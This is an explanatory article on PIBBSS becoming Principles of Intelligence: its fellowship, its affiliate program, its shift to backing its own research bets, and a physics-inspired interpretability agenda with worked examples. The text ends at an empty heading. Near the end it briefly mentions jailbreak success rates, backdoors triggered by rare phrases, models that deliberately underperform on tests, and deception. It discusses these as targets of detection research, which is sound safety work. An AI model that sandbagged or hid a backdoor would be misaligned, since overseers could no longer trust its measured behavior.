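# PIBBSS's strategy shift and its new name, Principles of Intelligence

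## What PIBBSS was, and how the change was announced

Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, is a small research organization in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It was called PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, until around the end of 2025. Nora Ammann and a collaborator known as TJ founded it in 2021, according to its fundraising page on the donation site Manifund. They wanted to bring ideas and people into AI safety from the fields that study intelligent behavior in nature and society. For the first two years, the organization mostly ran a summer fellowship. From early 2024, it put more of its resources into research directions of its own choosing. The fellowship continued throughout and still has the old name.

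PIBBSS gave 2022 as its starting year in an October 2023 call for applicants, but 2021 in later posts. Both are defensible. The post that introduced the fellowship is dated 18 December 2021 on the *PIBBSS* page of the forum LessWrong, and the first fellows started work the following summer.

### The fellowship

In 2021 the AI systems that most worried safety researchers did not exist yet, so nobody could experiment on them. Scientists had, however, long studied how brains, ant colonies, markets and legal systems adapt, learn and pursue goals. Ammann and TJ thought some of that knowledge would carry over to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. But hardly any alignment researchers had time to learn evolutionary biology properly, and evolutionary biologists had no particular reason to learn about alignment.

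The fellowship pairs a researcher from another field with a mentor from AI safety, and the fellow works full-time on a project with the mentor for about three months. In the first year, mentors proposed the projects, and the organizers took a mentor's willingness to spend a summer on an idea as a rough sign that it was worthwhile. The arrangement has since become more flexible. PrincInt's 2026 call, *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, does not require applicants to have their own project, because staff help them find a mentor and work out a project during the interviews.

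The first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows from fields including computational neuroscience, evolutionary biology, complex systems studies and the humanities. They shared an office and met for retreats in Oxford and Prague, according to PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the call for the following year's cohort. The format has stayed similar. In 2025 PIBBSS again offered fellows a mentor, a project connecting their field to AI safety, and in-person retreats. For its summer 2026 program in London, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and help with housing.

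The resulting work by fellows and collaborators varied a lot. One line of work drew on the collective behavior of army ants to think about what happens when many AI systems interact. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow in 2023, worked on whether tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The obvious danger in such work is an analogy that sounds illuminating but turns out to be shallow when examined. Pairing each fellow with a mentor offers some protection, because between them they know both fields being compared. The organizers said from the start that a few successes would have to make up for many failed attempts.

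People in the field call this kind of work "blue-sky" research, meaning basic research that is unlikely to succeed but could have a large payoff, and that is done without pressure to find an early application. In a comment on PIBBSS's fundraising page, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, another training program for AI safety researchers, used the term for most of the work PIBBSS supported. The dispute over the change of strategy is largely about whether PIBBSS was giving up such research.

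### Affiliates

On 10 October 2023 PIBBSS announced a second program, for "affiliates", whom it would pay and support for at least six months. It offered a salary of $5,000 a month, a call with staff roughly every two weeks, quarterly retreats, and money for conferences and computing, and it asked for quarterly progress reports. After six months it would review each affiliate for an extension to a year, and it raised the possibility of permanent positions. It expected to take on between two and six people over the next six months.

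PIBBSS presented all this as an experiment that it might scale up or down depending on what it learned. The stated purpose, which fit its earlier work fairly well, was for affiliates to develop their *personal* research agendas with support tailored to each of them. The call mentioned the organization's own "research bet", but this was still very broad, amounting to the founding idea that parallels between natural and artificial intelligence are worth studying. Physics was fifteenth in a list of sixteen disciplines that PIBBSS said its fellows and collaborators had drawn on, which also included ecology, linguistics and political theory.

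The program started at the beginning of 2024. Its first cohort's work included an information-theoretic study of lying in large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). Adam Shai, a neuroscientist and affiliate, studied the inside of a language model using computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must keep track of to predict its future.

Shai works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until its output is good. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, so people don't automatically know how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by taking a trained network apart and identifying which internal components work together to produce a given behavior. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay on the field, compares this to a biologist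 mapping the pathways in a cell. The ambitious version of the project aims to explain the network fully, while more modest versions aim only for whatever helps with a particular task.

### The hiring post of April 2024

PIBBSS came closest to announcing its new strategy in a job advertisement on 9 April 2024, where it explained the organization's direction before describing the jobs. It was recruiting for its core team but had no single role in mind. It wanted people with some mix of research, engineering and management skills who would help shape that direction.

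PIBBSS wrote that over the preceding months, and especially since the affiliate program began, it had been putting more of its resources into finding, testing and developing specific research bets that looked promising on its "inside-view". In this community, taking the inside view means relying on your own understanding of a problem rather than on what most experts think or what funders will pay for. The bets were therefore research directions that PIBBSS itself found promising, whether or not the rest of the field agreed.

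In the same statement, PIBBSS said it was also "directionally moving away from more generic field-building or talent-interventions". Field-building is work that helps a research field grow, such as events, introductions and reading groups. Talent interventions recruit and train people for the field, and the fellowship is a fair example. PIBBSS still did some of both, and might continue where the work fitted well with its research and would not happen without PIBBSS. It expected the shift to continue through 2024 and beyond, and possibly to accelerate. It also expected to rebrand soon.

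This is a change of emphasis from the call six months earlier. In October 2023 PIBBSS offered to help promising researchers pursue their own agendas. By April 2024 it was choosing which research directions to back. The change was one of degree, because the October call had already listed the promise of an applicant's research among its selection criteria, and any organization that picks researchers also picks research to some extent. Still, an organization that says it follows its own view of which directions are promising is asking people to trust its judgment of research, which is different from trusting it to find and support good people.

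PIBBSS was a small organization. According to the post, it had three full-time staff: Ammann; Lucas Teixeira, who ran programs; and Dušan Nešić, who ran operations. A shift in resources could therefore mean changing how two or three people spent their time. Since 2021 PIBBSS had supported about 50 researchers through the fellowship and organized more than 15 research events and workshops. It was also supporting five affiliates at the time of the post.

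Money gives a rough check on how far the balance moved. On its later fundraising page PIBBSS put the cost of one more fellow at about $30,000 for three months and the cost of an affiliate at about $50,000 for six, and warned that both numbers were approximate and perhaps too high. At those prices five affiliates cost $500,000 a year, and a summer with twenty fellows costs $600,000. So even a fully staffed affiliate program of the size PIBBSS had in April 2024 would have cost somewhat less than a fellowship of the size it ran in 2022. (This leaves out the time of the core staff, which is where a shift toward in-house research would show up first.)

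The same page suggests that the April post did not signal an end to the fellowship. PIBBSS listed research, talent and field-building as its three kinds of work, and wrote that as of January 2025 it would spend small, unrestricted donations on more fellows before more affiliates or technical staff. Its main budget request, for $3 million, covered a fellowship with 20 places and an average of seven full-time technical staff, more than twice the number of people on its entire payroll in April 2024. PIBBSS apparently planned to expand its research without shrinking the fellowship to pay for it.

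The April post attracted almost no public discussion, and on LessWrong it has 54 points and no comments. Shai published his results on the same forum a week later, and that post has 437 points and more than a hundred comments. Some of the difference is because the April post was a job advertisement, where few readers would look for a change of strategy. PIBBSS had stated its new direction publicly, but the argument over it came only months later.

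### The handover

On 1 July 2024 Ammann announced that she was stepping down as director. She had accepted a job as technical specialist on the Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Teixeira and Nešić took over as the executive team, with Teixeira in charge of research and Nešić continuing to run operations.

The dates suggest that the change of leader did not cause the change of strategy. The hiring post came out almost three months before the handover, when Ammann was still director. In her announcement, Ammann wrote that she had not considered leaving until the head of the ARIA program encouraged her to apply, and she credited the whole team with progress over the preceding months toward an "updated research & field building vision". Departing directors are usually polite, so her account is weak evidence on whether everyone agreed,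 but it is better evidence that the new direction was already under way when she left. Teixeira, who was closest to the new program, now set the research direction for the whole organization. Teixeira had joined a little over eight months before, at about the time of the first call for affiliates, and had been the affiliates' research manager ever since.

PIBBSS set up a board at the same time. Ammann joined it, and so did four others:

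- Tan Zhi Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT who had been involved with PIBBSS from the start
- Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training
- Ben Goldhaber, the director of FAR Labs, an AI safety workspace
- Gabriel Weil, the law professor and former fellow

Gietelink Oldenziel had a reputation for finding academics in theoretical fields and bringing them into AI safety, and PIBBSS named him as an adviser on recruiting them. Weil and Tan had closer ties to the earlier, broader PIBBSS.

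### The new name

PIBBSS had written in April 2024 that it would probably rebrand soon. "Soon" turned out to be more than a year and a half.

The public switch to the new name came between the autumn of 2025 and the first days of January 2026. The old name was still in use in July 2025, when Apart Research, which organizes short research competitions, billed PIBBSS as a partner in a weekend event on physics and AI safety. In the autumn, PIBBSS and Iliad, an organization for mathematical work on alignment, invited applications for a six-week research residency in London, with a deadline of 2 November 2025 and an application page on PIBBSS's old website. The new name appears in a notice about a fellowship, a postdoctoral position and an operations job, all with deadlines in January 2026, where the organization called itself "Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS)". The notice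 included a recording of one information session and a link to another on 9 January, so it went up before that date.

The legal name may have changed earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which lists grants recommended to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, gives the applicant's old name but lists "Principles of Intelligence" as the charity that would receive the money. That would fit an organization that had registered its new name but not yet started using it. But the Fund warns that it may update such details after publication, so the entry doesn't establish when the name changed.

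PrincInt does not appear to have published a separate announcement of the change. The list of posts on LessWrong, which runs to January 2026, includes calls for applications, retrospectives on three cohorts of fellows and the leadership handover, but nothing about the name. When PrincInt launched PIRAMID, its internal research division, in July 2026, *Introducing PIRAMID* noted the change only with the same two words in brackets, "formerly PIBBSS".

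The only public explanation on record is in the hiring post of April 2024, where PIBBSS wrote that a rebrand would "better reflect the evolving scope and nature of our vision". That explains why PIBBSS wanted a new name, but the post came long before the new name appeared and doesn't explain why it chose this one. "Principles of Intelligence" drops the original's reference to biological and social systems. The change may reflect the turn toward physics, though PrincInt has not said so, or a wish for something shorter than the original nine-word name.

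## The organization's case for backing its own research bets

Ammann explained her reasons for the change in a public comment in September 2024. By then she sat on PIBBSS's board but no longer ran the organization, and she warned readers not to treat her as an authority on what it would do next. She wrote that her thinking had started to shift in the summer of 2023 because, after two years, she was not fully satisfied with the research PIBBSS had produced.

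She thought theorists working from theory alone struggle to decide what to work on next, or even to tell whether they are making progress. She had seen many attractive theoretical ideas come to nothing because nobody turned their abstract terms into something researchers could measure or use. An experiment that might fail gives a theorist a reason to drop one idea and pursue another. PIBBSS called this "bridging the theory-practice gap".

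Ammann still wanted research to start from theory. PIBBSS would look for ambitious projects that drew on other disciplines and could be checked repeatedly against real systems. It would not reject a project for lacking a test, but the researchers' next job would be to find one. Success, for Ammann, meant theories good enough that people could use them to design systems that reliably do what their designers intended.

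PIBBSS's earlier reviews partly support her view. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS listed the shortage of communicable output first among its failures, although it judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. It partly blamed academic incentives, because fellows sometimes aimed for a paper when a forum post would have exposed the idea to criticism sooner. In 2023 the organizers asked fellows for three written reports and ended the summer with a public symposium. Ammann and Nešić then wrote that they were "considerably more excited" about the research.

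That is slightly at odds with Ammann's later account, but both can be true. Reports and deadlines get people to write their ideas down, but they don't help much with a theory that nobody knows how to test. The 2023 review also mentions a move toward research directions based on PIBBSS's own judgment, so Ammann did not invent this explanation afterward.

### Idea Readiness Levels

Engineers rate new technology by "technology readiness levels", from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for equipment proven in use. Ammann adapted this scale to research as "Idea Readiness Levels". She didn't define each level, but she said that by levels 5 to 7, other researchers are discussing an idea and there is enough visible evidence for its supporters to make their own case for it. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3 to that point, after which she thought it was no longer the organization best placed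 to help. She knew of few places, if any, where people could quickly test and rework ideas at the early levels.

A summer is short for this, especially for fellows from other fields, who had to spend some of it learning about AI risk. Before announcing the affiliate program, PIBBSS had raised the idea of a program of six months or more in its review of the 2022 fellowship. In its call for affiliates, PIBBSS hoped that some of them would found research groups or win independent funding, which are roughly the outward signs of reaching levels 5 to 7. Kidd, who objected to other parts of the shift, agreed about the time needed, and wrote on PIBBSS's fundraising page that the ideal training period for people who connect theory with experiments is 12 to 24 months.

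### Computational mechanics as the model case

Ammann's example of how PIBBSS could help an idea was Shai's work on computational mechanics, the physics theory of prediction. Shai and his collaborators applied the theory to transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

One example from their work is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and then starts again. You know the rule but arrive partway through, so you give each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. The machine then prints a 1. It always prints 1 at the second position but only half the time at the coin flip, so you now think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin flip comes next and a 1/3 chance that the cycle is about to restart. If it prints another 1, you know this was the coin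 flip and a 0 must follow.

A set of probabilities like this is called a belief state. Write your current belief as a row of numbers η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities that the machine prints x while moving from one hidden state to another. After you see x, your new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

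Different beliefs can give the same odds for the next digit. If the first digits you see are 0 and then 1, you know the coin flip is next, so the odds are even. If you see 1 and then 0, the odds are also even, but because you can't tell whether the machine is at the first or the second position. An observer who remembered only the odds would lose this distinction and predict worse later. So a network trained only to predict the next token should still keep track of more than the next token's odds.

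Shai's forum post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* gave the first results in April 2024, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reported further tests in a paper with the same title. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about the three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 these points form a fractal. The transformer represented its input at each position with 64 numbers. When the researchers used linear regression to estimate the beliefs from those numbers, the estimates formed the same fractal.

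With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle.

The researchers tested the claim about the future more directly with another process, which has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. They compared distances between the network's internal representations with distances between the true beliefs and found a close match (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The match with next-token odds was much weaker, at 0.31. The full pattern appeared only when they combined all the network's layers.

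These processes were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. For ordinary language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so a model would have to compress them somehow. The researchers also did not test whether the network carries out the belief updating itself. Two years later, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) was still investigating whether models trained on ordinary text form similar shapes.

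PIBBSS began contributing partway through the research. A Lightspeed Grant paid for the early work, which continued after Shai became an affiliate. Teixeira, a former research engineer, was a co-author, and PIBBSS claimed in its funding memo that it had significantly improved the quality and speed of the experiments. This fits its view that senior theorists in AI safety often lacked experience in machine learning engineering. In the April post, Shai also announced that he and Paul Riechers, a physicist, had funding to start a research organization, Simplex. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Shai said that PIBBSS had helped both of them with the research and with starting Simplex.

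Simplex has since done well by the standard Ammann set. Shai and colleagues presented the paper in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By July 2025 Simplex had funding from the Astera Institute, a growing team and three more projects to report. One addressed a puzzle in the original result. Belief updating goes one step at a time, but a transformer processes its input tokens in parallel. Simplex worked out what beliefs should look like under parallel processing, and found roughly the predicted shapes partway through the network. This is the back-and-forth between theory and experiment that Ammann wanted, and Riechers described Simplex's method in almost the same terms in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025).

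But Ammann added that the idea was already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support it. Shai had come across computational mechanics about eight years before the interview with AXRP, and Riechers had done a doctorate in the group of Jim Crutchfield, the field's leading figure. Gietelink Oldenziel, who later joined PIBBSS's board, had talked to each of them about applying it to neural networks. Shai's post appeared about three and a half months after the affiliate program began, which is not much longer than a fellowship. So although the case is good evidence that PIBBSS can help a strong project, it is weak evidence that early ideas need a year of support.

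### Today's models as proxies

Teixeira defended the emphasis on experiments by arguing that some researchers underrate what people learn from quick experiments, including when they are trying to come up with new concepts. These researchers conclude that, since nobody can experiment on future AI systems, they should spend a long time on philosophy, then develop the mathematics, and leave engineering until last.

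Teixeira interpreted PIBBSS's founding idea as the study of stand-ins for future AI. Brains and ant colonies are stand-ins, and so are current language models, which are arguably more like future AI and therefore worth experimenting on often. But Teixeira warned that researchers who forget these models are only stand-ins will make characteristic mistakes. For example, they might mistake a quirk of today's chatbots for a general fact about intelligence.

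A theory can help here if it covers more than the system being tested. Computational mechanics applies to any optimal predictor, not just transformers. At a hackathon that PIBBSS ran with Simplex and Apart, one participant found the same belief geometry in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step. This result is encouraging, though it still comes from toy problems. Simplex acknowledged in its 2024 funding request that real models are not optimal predictors, and that its approach might be useless for interpretability if too much depends on the details of each architecture.

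### The funding memo

PIBBSS explained the larger purpose of these bets in a memo on its fundraising page, first posted in 2024 and later edited. It compared AI with bridge-building. Early bridges often collapsed, but modern engineers can quantify the chance that a bridge will fail under a given load. PIBBSS wanted similarly precise statements about how an AI system will behave, and described two approaches. The top-down approach is to build systems with constraints that allow only actions specified as safe. PIBBSS chose the bottom-up approach, which is to understand how AI systems learn and behave well enough to predict what they will do in training and in use.

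PIBBSS gave significant weight to superintelligent AI arriving in roughly 3 to 15 years, possibly with a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability that might make existing safety methods fail. Counting from 2024, the early end of that range is 2027, and a mature science of AI was always very unlikely by then. Civil engineering took a couple of centuries to become as reliable as it is now. PIBBSS argued that better science would also help if the change were gradual and people slowly handed over more decisions to AI. That makes the bet less dependent on one scenario, though the science would still take as long to develop.

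The memo places PIBBSS between two established camps. PIBBSS agreed with purely theoretical groups that strong safety guarantees will need new concepts, but it expected experiments on current models to be more useful for finding those concepts. Like mainstream researchers, it favored quick experiments, but it disliked much of machine learning culture, especially the pursuit of higher benchmark scores, and thought tests of a model's outward behavior could never be enough.

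PIBBSS had a more specific complaint about mechanistic interpretability, where researchers often label a component inside a model by the inputs that activate it. It thought too few of them tried to rule out chance or spurious correlations. It also wanted more work on "faithfulness", or whether an explanation describes the mechanism a model actually uses. Shai's paper does well on the first point because of the shuffled control. It does less well on faithfulness, since finding beliefs in a network by regression doesn't show that the network uses them. Simplex listed a first attempt at a causal test among the hackathon's highlights.

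PIBBSS offered donors three budgets:

| Budget | Operations | Technical staff (average) | Fellowship | Reading groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 12 months | 4 | 10 fellows | 2 a year |
| $3 million | 18 months | 7 | 20 fellows | 3 a year |
| $5.1 million | 24 months | 8 | 20 fellows, for two years | 5 a year |

The two larger budgets also included hiring someone to lead the fellowship. Assuming 20 fellows in each year of the largest budget, all three budgets pay for about five or six months of technical staff time per fellow, so with less money PIBBSS planned to cut research and the fellowship roughly in proportion. The longer budgets also suited a strategy that depends on patience. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on the admissions team, commented on the page that, as far as Leech knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year of funding in hand.

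### Whether the success can be repeated

One success like Simplex is weak support for a strategy. An organization that makes several risky bets will sometimes get a good result even if its judgment is ordinary, and Shai might have succeeded with another funder. The first affiliates also produced the study of lying in language models. A workshop at ICML, another machine learning conference, accepted it, which is a respectable result but a much smaller one than a new research organization. Weil's work on tort law, a notable success from the fellowship, did not depend on PIBBSS choosing a research direction.

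The way PIBBSS chose affiliates makes the record harder to interpret. Its October 2023 call asked for people who could direct their own research, already understood AI risk well and had evidence of good research judgment. These criteria are sensible, but they favor people whose ideas are already partly developed. A better test of Ammann's proposal would be an idea that began at level 1 or 2 and that people outside PIBBSS later took up.

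Starting around the beginning of 2025, PrincInt hired a later group of affiliates to test candidate research directions, and several went on to lead PIRAMID, its internal research division. Unlike Simplex, which had to win over outside funders as a separate organization, PIRAMID stayed in-house. Its creation is therefore better evidence that PrincInt has confidence in the work than that the wider field finds it useful.

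## The new agenda: statistical physics for understanding neural networks

PrincInt's main research bet is that the methods physicists use on large, disordered systems can help explain what happens inside neural networks. This bet grew out of "horizon scanning", in which Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Teixeira searched other fields for ideas that AI safety researchers were neglecting. According to PIBBSS's *Call for Collaboration* (2025), staff would pick a promising area, explain it to AI safety researchers, narrow it down with advice from both fields, and then recruit people to work on it. They called such an area an "opportunity space", a term borrowed from ARIA, the agency Ammann had left PIBBSS to join.

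They chose renormalization, which physicists use to work out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. *Renormalization Redux*, an early post in the series, argued that interest in applying quantum field theory to neural networks was growing, but that AI safety researchers mostly missed the work because much of it was hard to follow without a physics background. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025), published on 31 March, set out research programs to go with a longer roadmap. The call for collaborators followed, with a deadline of 27 April.

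PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 to $10,000 a month for a few months to a year, and weekly meetings with Greenspan and Vaintrob. In October 2023 it had recruited affiliates to develop their own agendas. Under its April 2024 strategy, it now required applicants to explain how their project served one or both of two programs it had defined, and it would reject proposals that put progress in physics ahead of AI safety.

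### Renormalization in a chain of magnets

In a long row of tiny magnets, or spins, each spin points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins tend to match, and the coupling K sets how strongly. Each neighboring pair s₁, s₂ contributes a factor of e^(K s₁s₂) to the probability of an arrangement. With K = 1, neighbors match about 88% of the time.

Now suppose you can see only every second spin. Take three in a row and add up the two possibilities for the middle one:

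$$\sum_{s_2=\pm 1} e^{K s_2 (s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big)$$

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins match and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between the outer spins would give the same ratio if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, so

$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$$

You can now forget the middle spins and repeat the process on the ones that remain. Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After these three rounds, the remaining spins are eight places apart in the original chain, and neighboring ones match only about 56% of the time. With enough rounds, the remaining spins look like a row of coin flips for any finite starting value of K.

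Physicists call a quantity "irrelevant" if it shrinks under this procedure and "relevant" if it grows. The idea is appealing for AI because a network with billions of weights might also have a few relevant quantities that govern its behavior, while most of the rest have little effect.

The choice of what to remove matters a great deal, even for magnets. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) that removing spins in this simple way from a two-dimensional grid gives an exact description, but in it distant spins interact directly. Cutting those long-range interactions by hand makes the description simple again but no longer exact.

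### What counts as scale in a network

Greenspan proposed applying renormalization to the data, the network's activations, and training. A physical model of how the data arise would let researchers study their structure separately from any network. Researchers could replace the activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input, with a smaller set of summary variables. Training starts from random weights, so it resembles the random processes that physicists study. Existing theory describes training well in some simple limits, but those approximations fail for more realistic networks.

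The agenda also distinguishes the network's own compression of its data ("implicit" renormalization) from the simplification a researcher makes afterward ("explicit" renormalization). The researcher's simplification is faithful only if it follows the network's compression.

In the chain, scale is distance. Image generators called diffusion models have something fairly close to this. They learn to remove noise in steps, recovering overall shapes first and textures later, so the noise level gives a natural order from coarse to fine. Language models have no single obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including the length of text, the layers of the network and the strength of patterns in its activity. They suspect that the right scale, if there is one, combines several of these.

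Existing tools can also impose their own scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If researchers make the list longer, a "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Because the researchers choose the length of the list, these levels of detail may not be ones the model itself uses.

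Even the direction of coarse-graining is open to dispute. One reader of the roadmap objected that Greenspan had it backward, because a network generalizes by discarding detail and so should go from fine to coarse. Greenspan replied that this fairly described a trained network processing an input, but that training adds detail, and that the layers could also be seen as refining features. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the analogy doesn't determine which way to coarse-grain, so researchers will have to find out by experiment.

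The February 2026 paper by Greenspan, Berman and colleagues has twelve authors, half from PrincInt and the rest from universities and institutes in Europe and Canada. They most want "separation of scales" from physics. For a network, this would guarantee that changing only the discarded details cannot alter some chosen behavior by more than a small, known amount. This would limit how much dangerous behavior could go unnoticed in parts of a model that nobody has inspected.

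Physicists can prove separation of scales for some systems, but nobody has yet done so for a realistic neural network. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first rigorous results to come from toy models. They warn that guarantees may weaken in messier settings, and that some features may be "dangerously irrelevant", meaning they shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behavior. A hidden behavior that only a rare phrase triggers might be such a feature. The guarantee would also cover only the behavior researchers chose to measure, and some behavior, such as deception, is hard to measure. The paper predicts "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" between physics and AI.

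### From PIAMI to PIRAMID

By 2026 the agenda had grown beyond renormalization into Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability (PIAMI), a research program that PrincInt shares with academic groups. PrincInt advertised for temporary researchers and engineers to help finish papers for NeurIPS, with a deadline of 22 March.

In April 2026 PrincInt held its second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety. One speaker had used a model of disordered magnets to predict how the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards) rises with the number of tries. Another had adapted a method for spotting rare events in particle physics to look for unusual internal states in language models. PrincInt reported afterward that many participants wanted to collaborate or move into the area, but that many knew only part of the AI safety literature. Some talks covered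 only physics or only applications.

PIRAMID followed in July. In its announcement, PrincInt argued that anyone who interprets a network treats some of its structure as signal and the rest as noise, usually without saying so. Randomness enters through the initial weights, the data, the training procedure and the measuring tool. An explanation that doesn't account for this randomness is therefore unlikely to be faithful, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

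There is good evidence that the problem is real. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites research on sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The features these autoencoders found scored almost as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained networks. But researchers found this with an ordinary control experiment, without statistical physics. The better argument for physics is that a theory of how networks learn might still apply when architectures change, while a method tuned to today's models might stop working.

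PrincInt also conceded that fully reverse engineering an AI system is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for scalable alignment (alignment methods that keep working as systems become more capable). A developer might find another way to make a system safe, and understanding a system doesn't by itself make it do what the developer wants. PrincInt treats full reverse engineering as a proxy for its actual goal, which is enough transparency to make confident and faithful statements about what a model computes.

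PIRAMID has three teams:

- **Learning theory**, led by Vaintrob, looks for statistics that are simpler than a full list of weights but more informative than a benchmark score. Its target was a case study running from a toy model to a real one, in which such a statistic predicts and explains a change in a network's abilities or in how it generalizes. It gave itself "the next few months".
- **Interpretability applications**, led by Andrew Mack, builds tools. It aimed to have a suite of them within a year that would run at scale and help with practical problems such as finding backdoors or catching models that deliberately underperform on tests.
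- **Data models and validation**, led by Ari Brill, makes artificial datasets with a known structure. It planned to turn them into a public benchmark within a year.

The theorists predict what structure a network will learn, the tool builders try to find and change that structure, and Brill's datasets let both groups check their results against a known answer. If a tool finds features scattered across a network where the theory predicted a hierarchy, then the theory or the tool is wrong, or the dataset lacks something. But all three teams might share a mistaken assumption, for example that real data are hierarchical in the way Brill's are. The tests on practical problems are the best protection against that.

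### Data with a known answer

Brill's datasets come from percolation theory. If you fill in a few squares of a grid at random, you get small islands. As you fill in more, one island eventually stretches across the whole grid. At the threshold where this first happens, there are islands of many sizes, and each looks similar at different magnifications. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) uses a version with many dimensions, where the islands contain no loops and the mathematics is well understood.

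The researchers give an island a hierarchy by starting with separate points and joining neighbors in random order. Each time two groups merge, the new group gets a random value. A point's target, the number a network must learn to predict, is the sum of its own value and those of all the groups it belongs to, divided by the square root of the number of values. This resembles a taxonomy, in which a terrier is also a dog and a mammal, but here the researchers know every category and exactly how much it contributes to the target.

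They trained small networks on a single island of 200,000 points and on a dataset of 2 million points from which they had removed the smallest islands. The table gives the share of variation in the targets that each method explained.

| Method | One island | Many islands |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 51% | 39% |
| Copying the nearest point's value | 94% | 86% |
| Neural network | 94% | 88% |

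The network's accuracy doesn't show that it learned the hierarchy, because copying the nearest point works about as well. So the researchers tested whether a linear formula could recover the groups' values from the network's activations. It could, with less error than from the raw input, although the advantage was smaller for groups containing many points.

They found no clear progression from layer to layer. If the network coarse-grained its data layer by layer, you might expect some layers to represent large groups better and others to represent small groups better. This is mild evidence against treating depth as the natural scale, at least in a toy network with three blocks of layers.

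The data are lists of numbers, not text, and the experiments are correlational. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson had also not yet tried a sparse autoencoder on the data to see whether it makes the same mistakes as it does on language models, which is the sort of test a benchmark would need.

### Finding features from a network's sensitivity to its weights

Most methods for finding features look at a network's activations. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, started instead from how the output would change if you adjusted each weight slightly. Two inputs count as similar if adjusting the same weights would affect the output in the same way for both. For outputs i and j, the formula is

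$$K_{ij}(x,x')=\nabla_W f_i(x)\cdot\nabla_W f_j(x')$$

where ∇f lists how sensitive an output is to each of the weights W, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its leading eigenvectors, which are the strongest patterns in this table of similarities, assign a score to every input, so each one is a candidate feature. Ranking them by strength also gives one possible notion of scale.

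When a network's weights barely move during training, the kernel determines exactly what the network learns. The weights of realistic networks usually move much more than that. Lin suggested that the kernel would still be informative for them, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

The first test used a small network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 29, as you add hours on a clock. Researchers already knew that such a network solves the problem with waves of different frequencies. The kernel had two distinct blocks of 56 strong eigenvectors. On a scale where 28 means perfect overlap, the first block scored 27.54 against the waves for one of the input numbers, and the second scored 26.53 against the waves for the sum of the two inputs. Random directions scored about 1.8.

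The second block's score is lower but more interesting, because that block came to match the waves only during training. Its match improved fastest around the time the network began to solve problems it had not seen. The first block matched the waves before any training because of how the network and the data were set up, so its score is little evidence of what the network learned. Lin found similar overlaps in a one-layer transformer.

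Lin then ran Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, on 1,024 snippets of simple children's stories. Lin tested whether the eigenvectors could identify grammatical features of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense, and compared them with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a set of numbers, applied to the model's activations. Each method used 25 directions per layer.

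The kernel did better than a simple method on 13 of 14 features. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 for plurals against 0.72, and 0.994 for nouns against 0.964. The improvement was consistent but modest, averaging about 0.03. Lin did not compare the kernel with a sparse autoencoder, because the dataset was probably too small to train one. Lin also did not show that changing the model along these directions would change its behavior, which a test of faithfulness would require.

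### A model built to be easier to read

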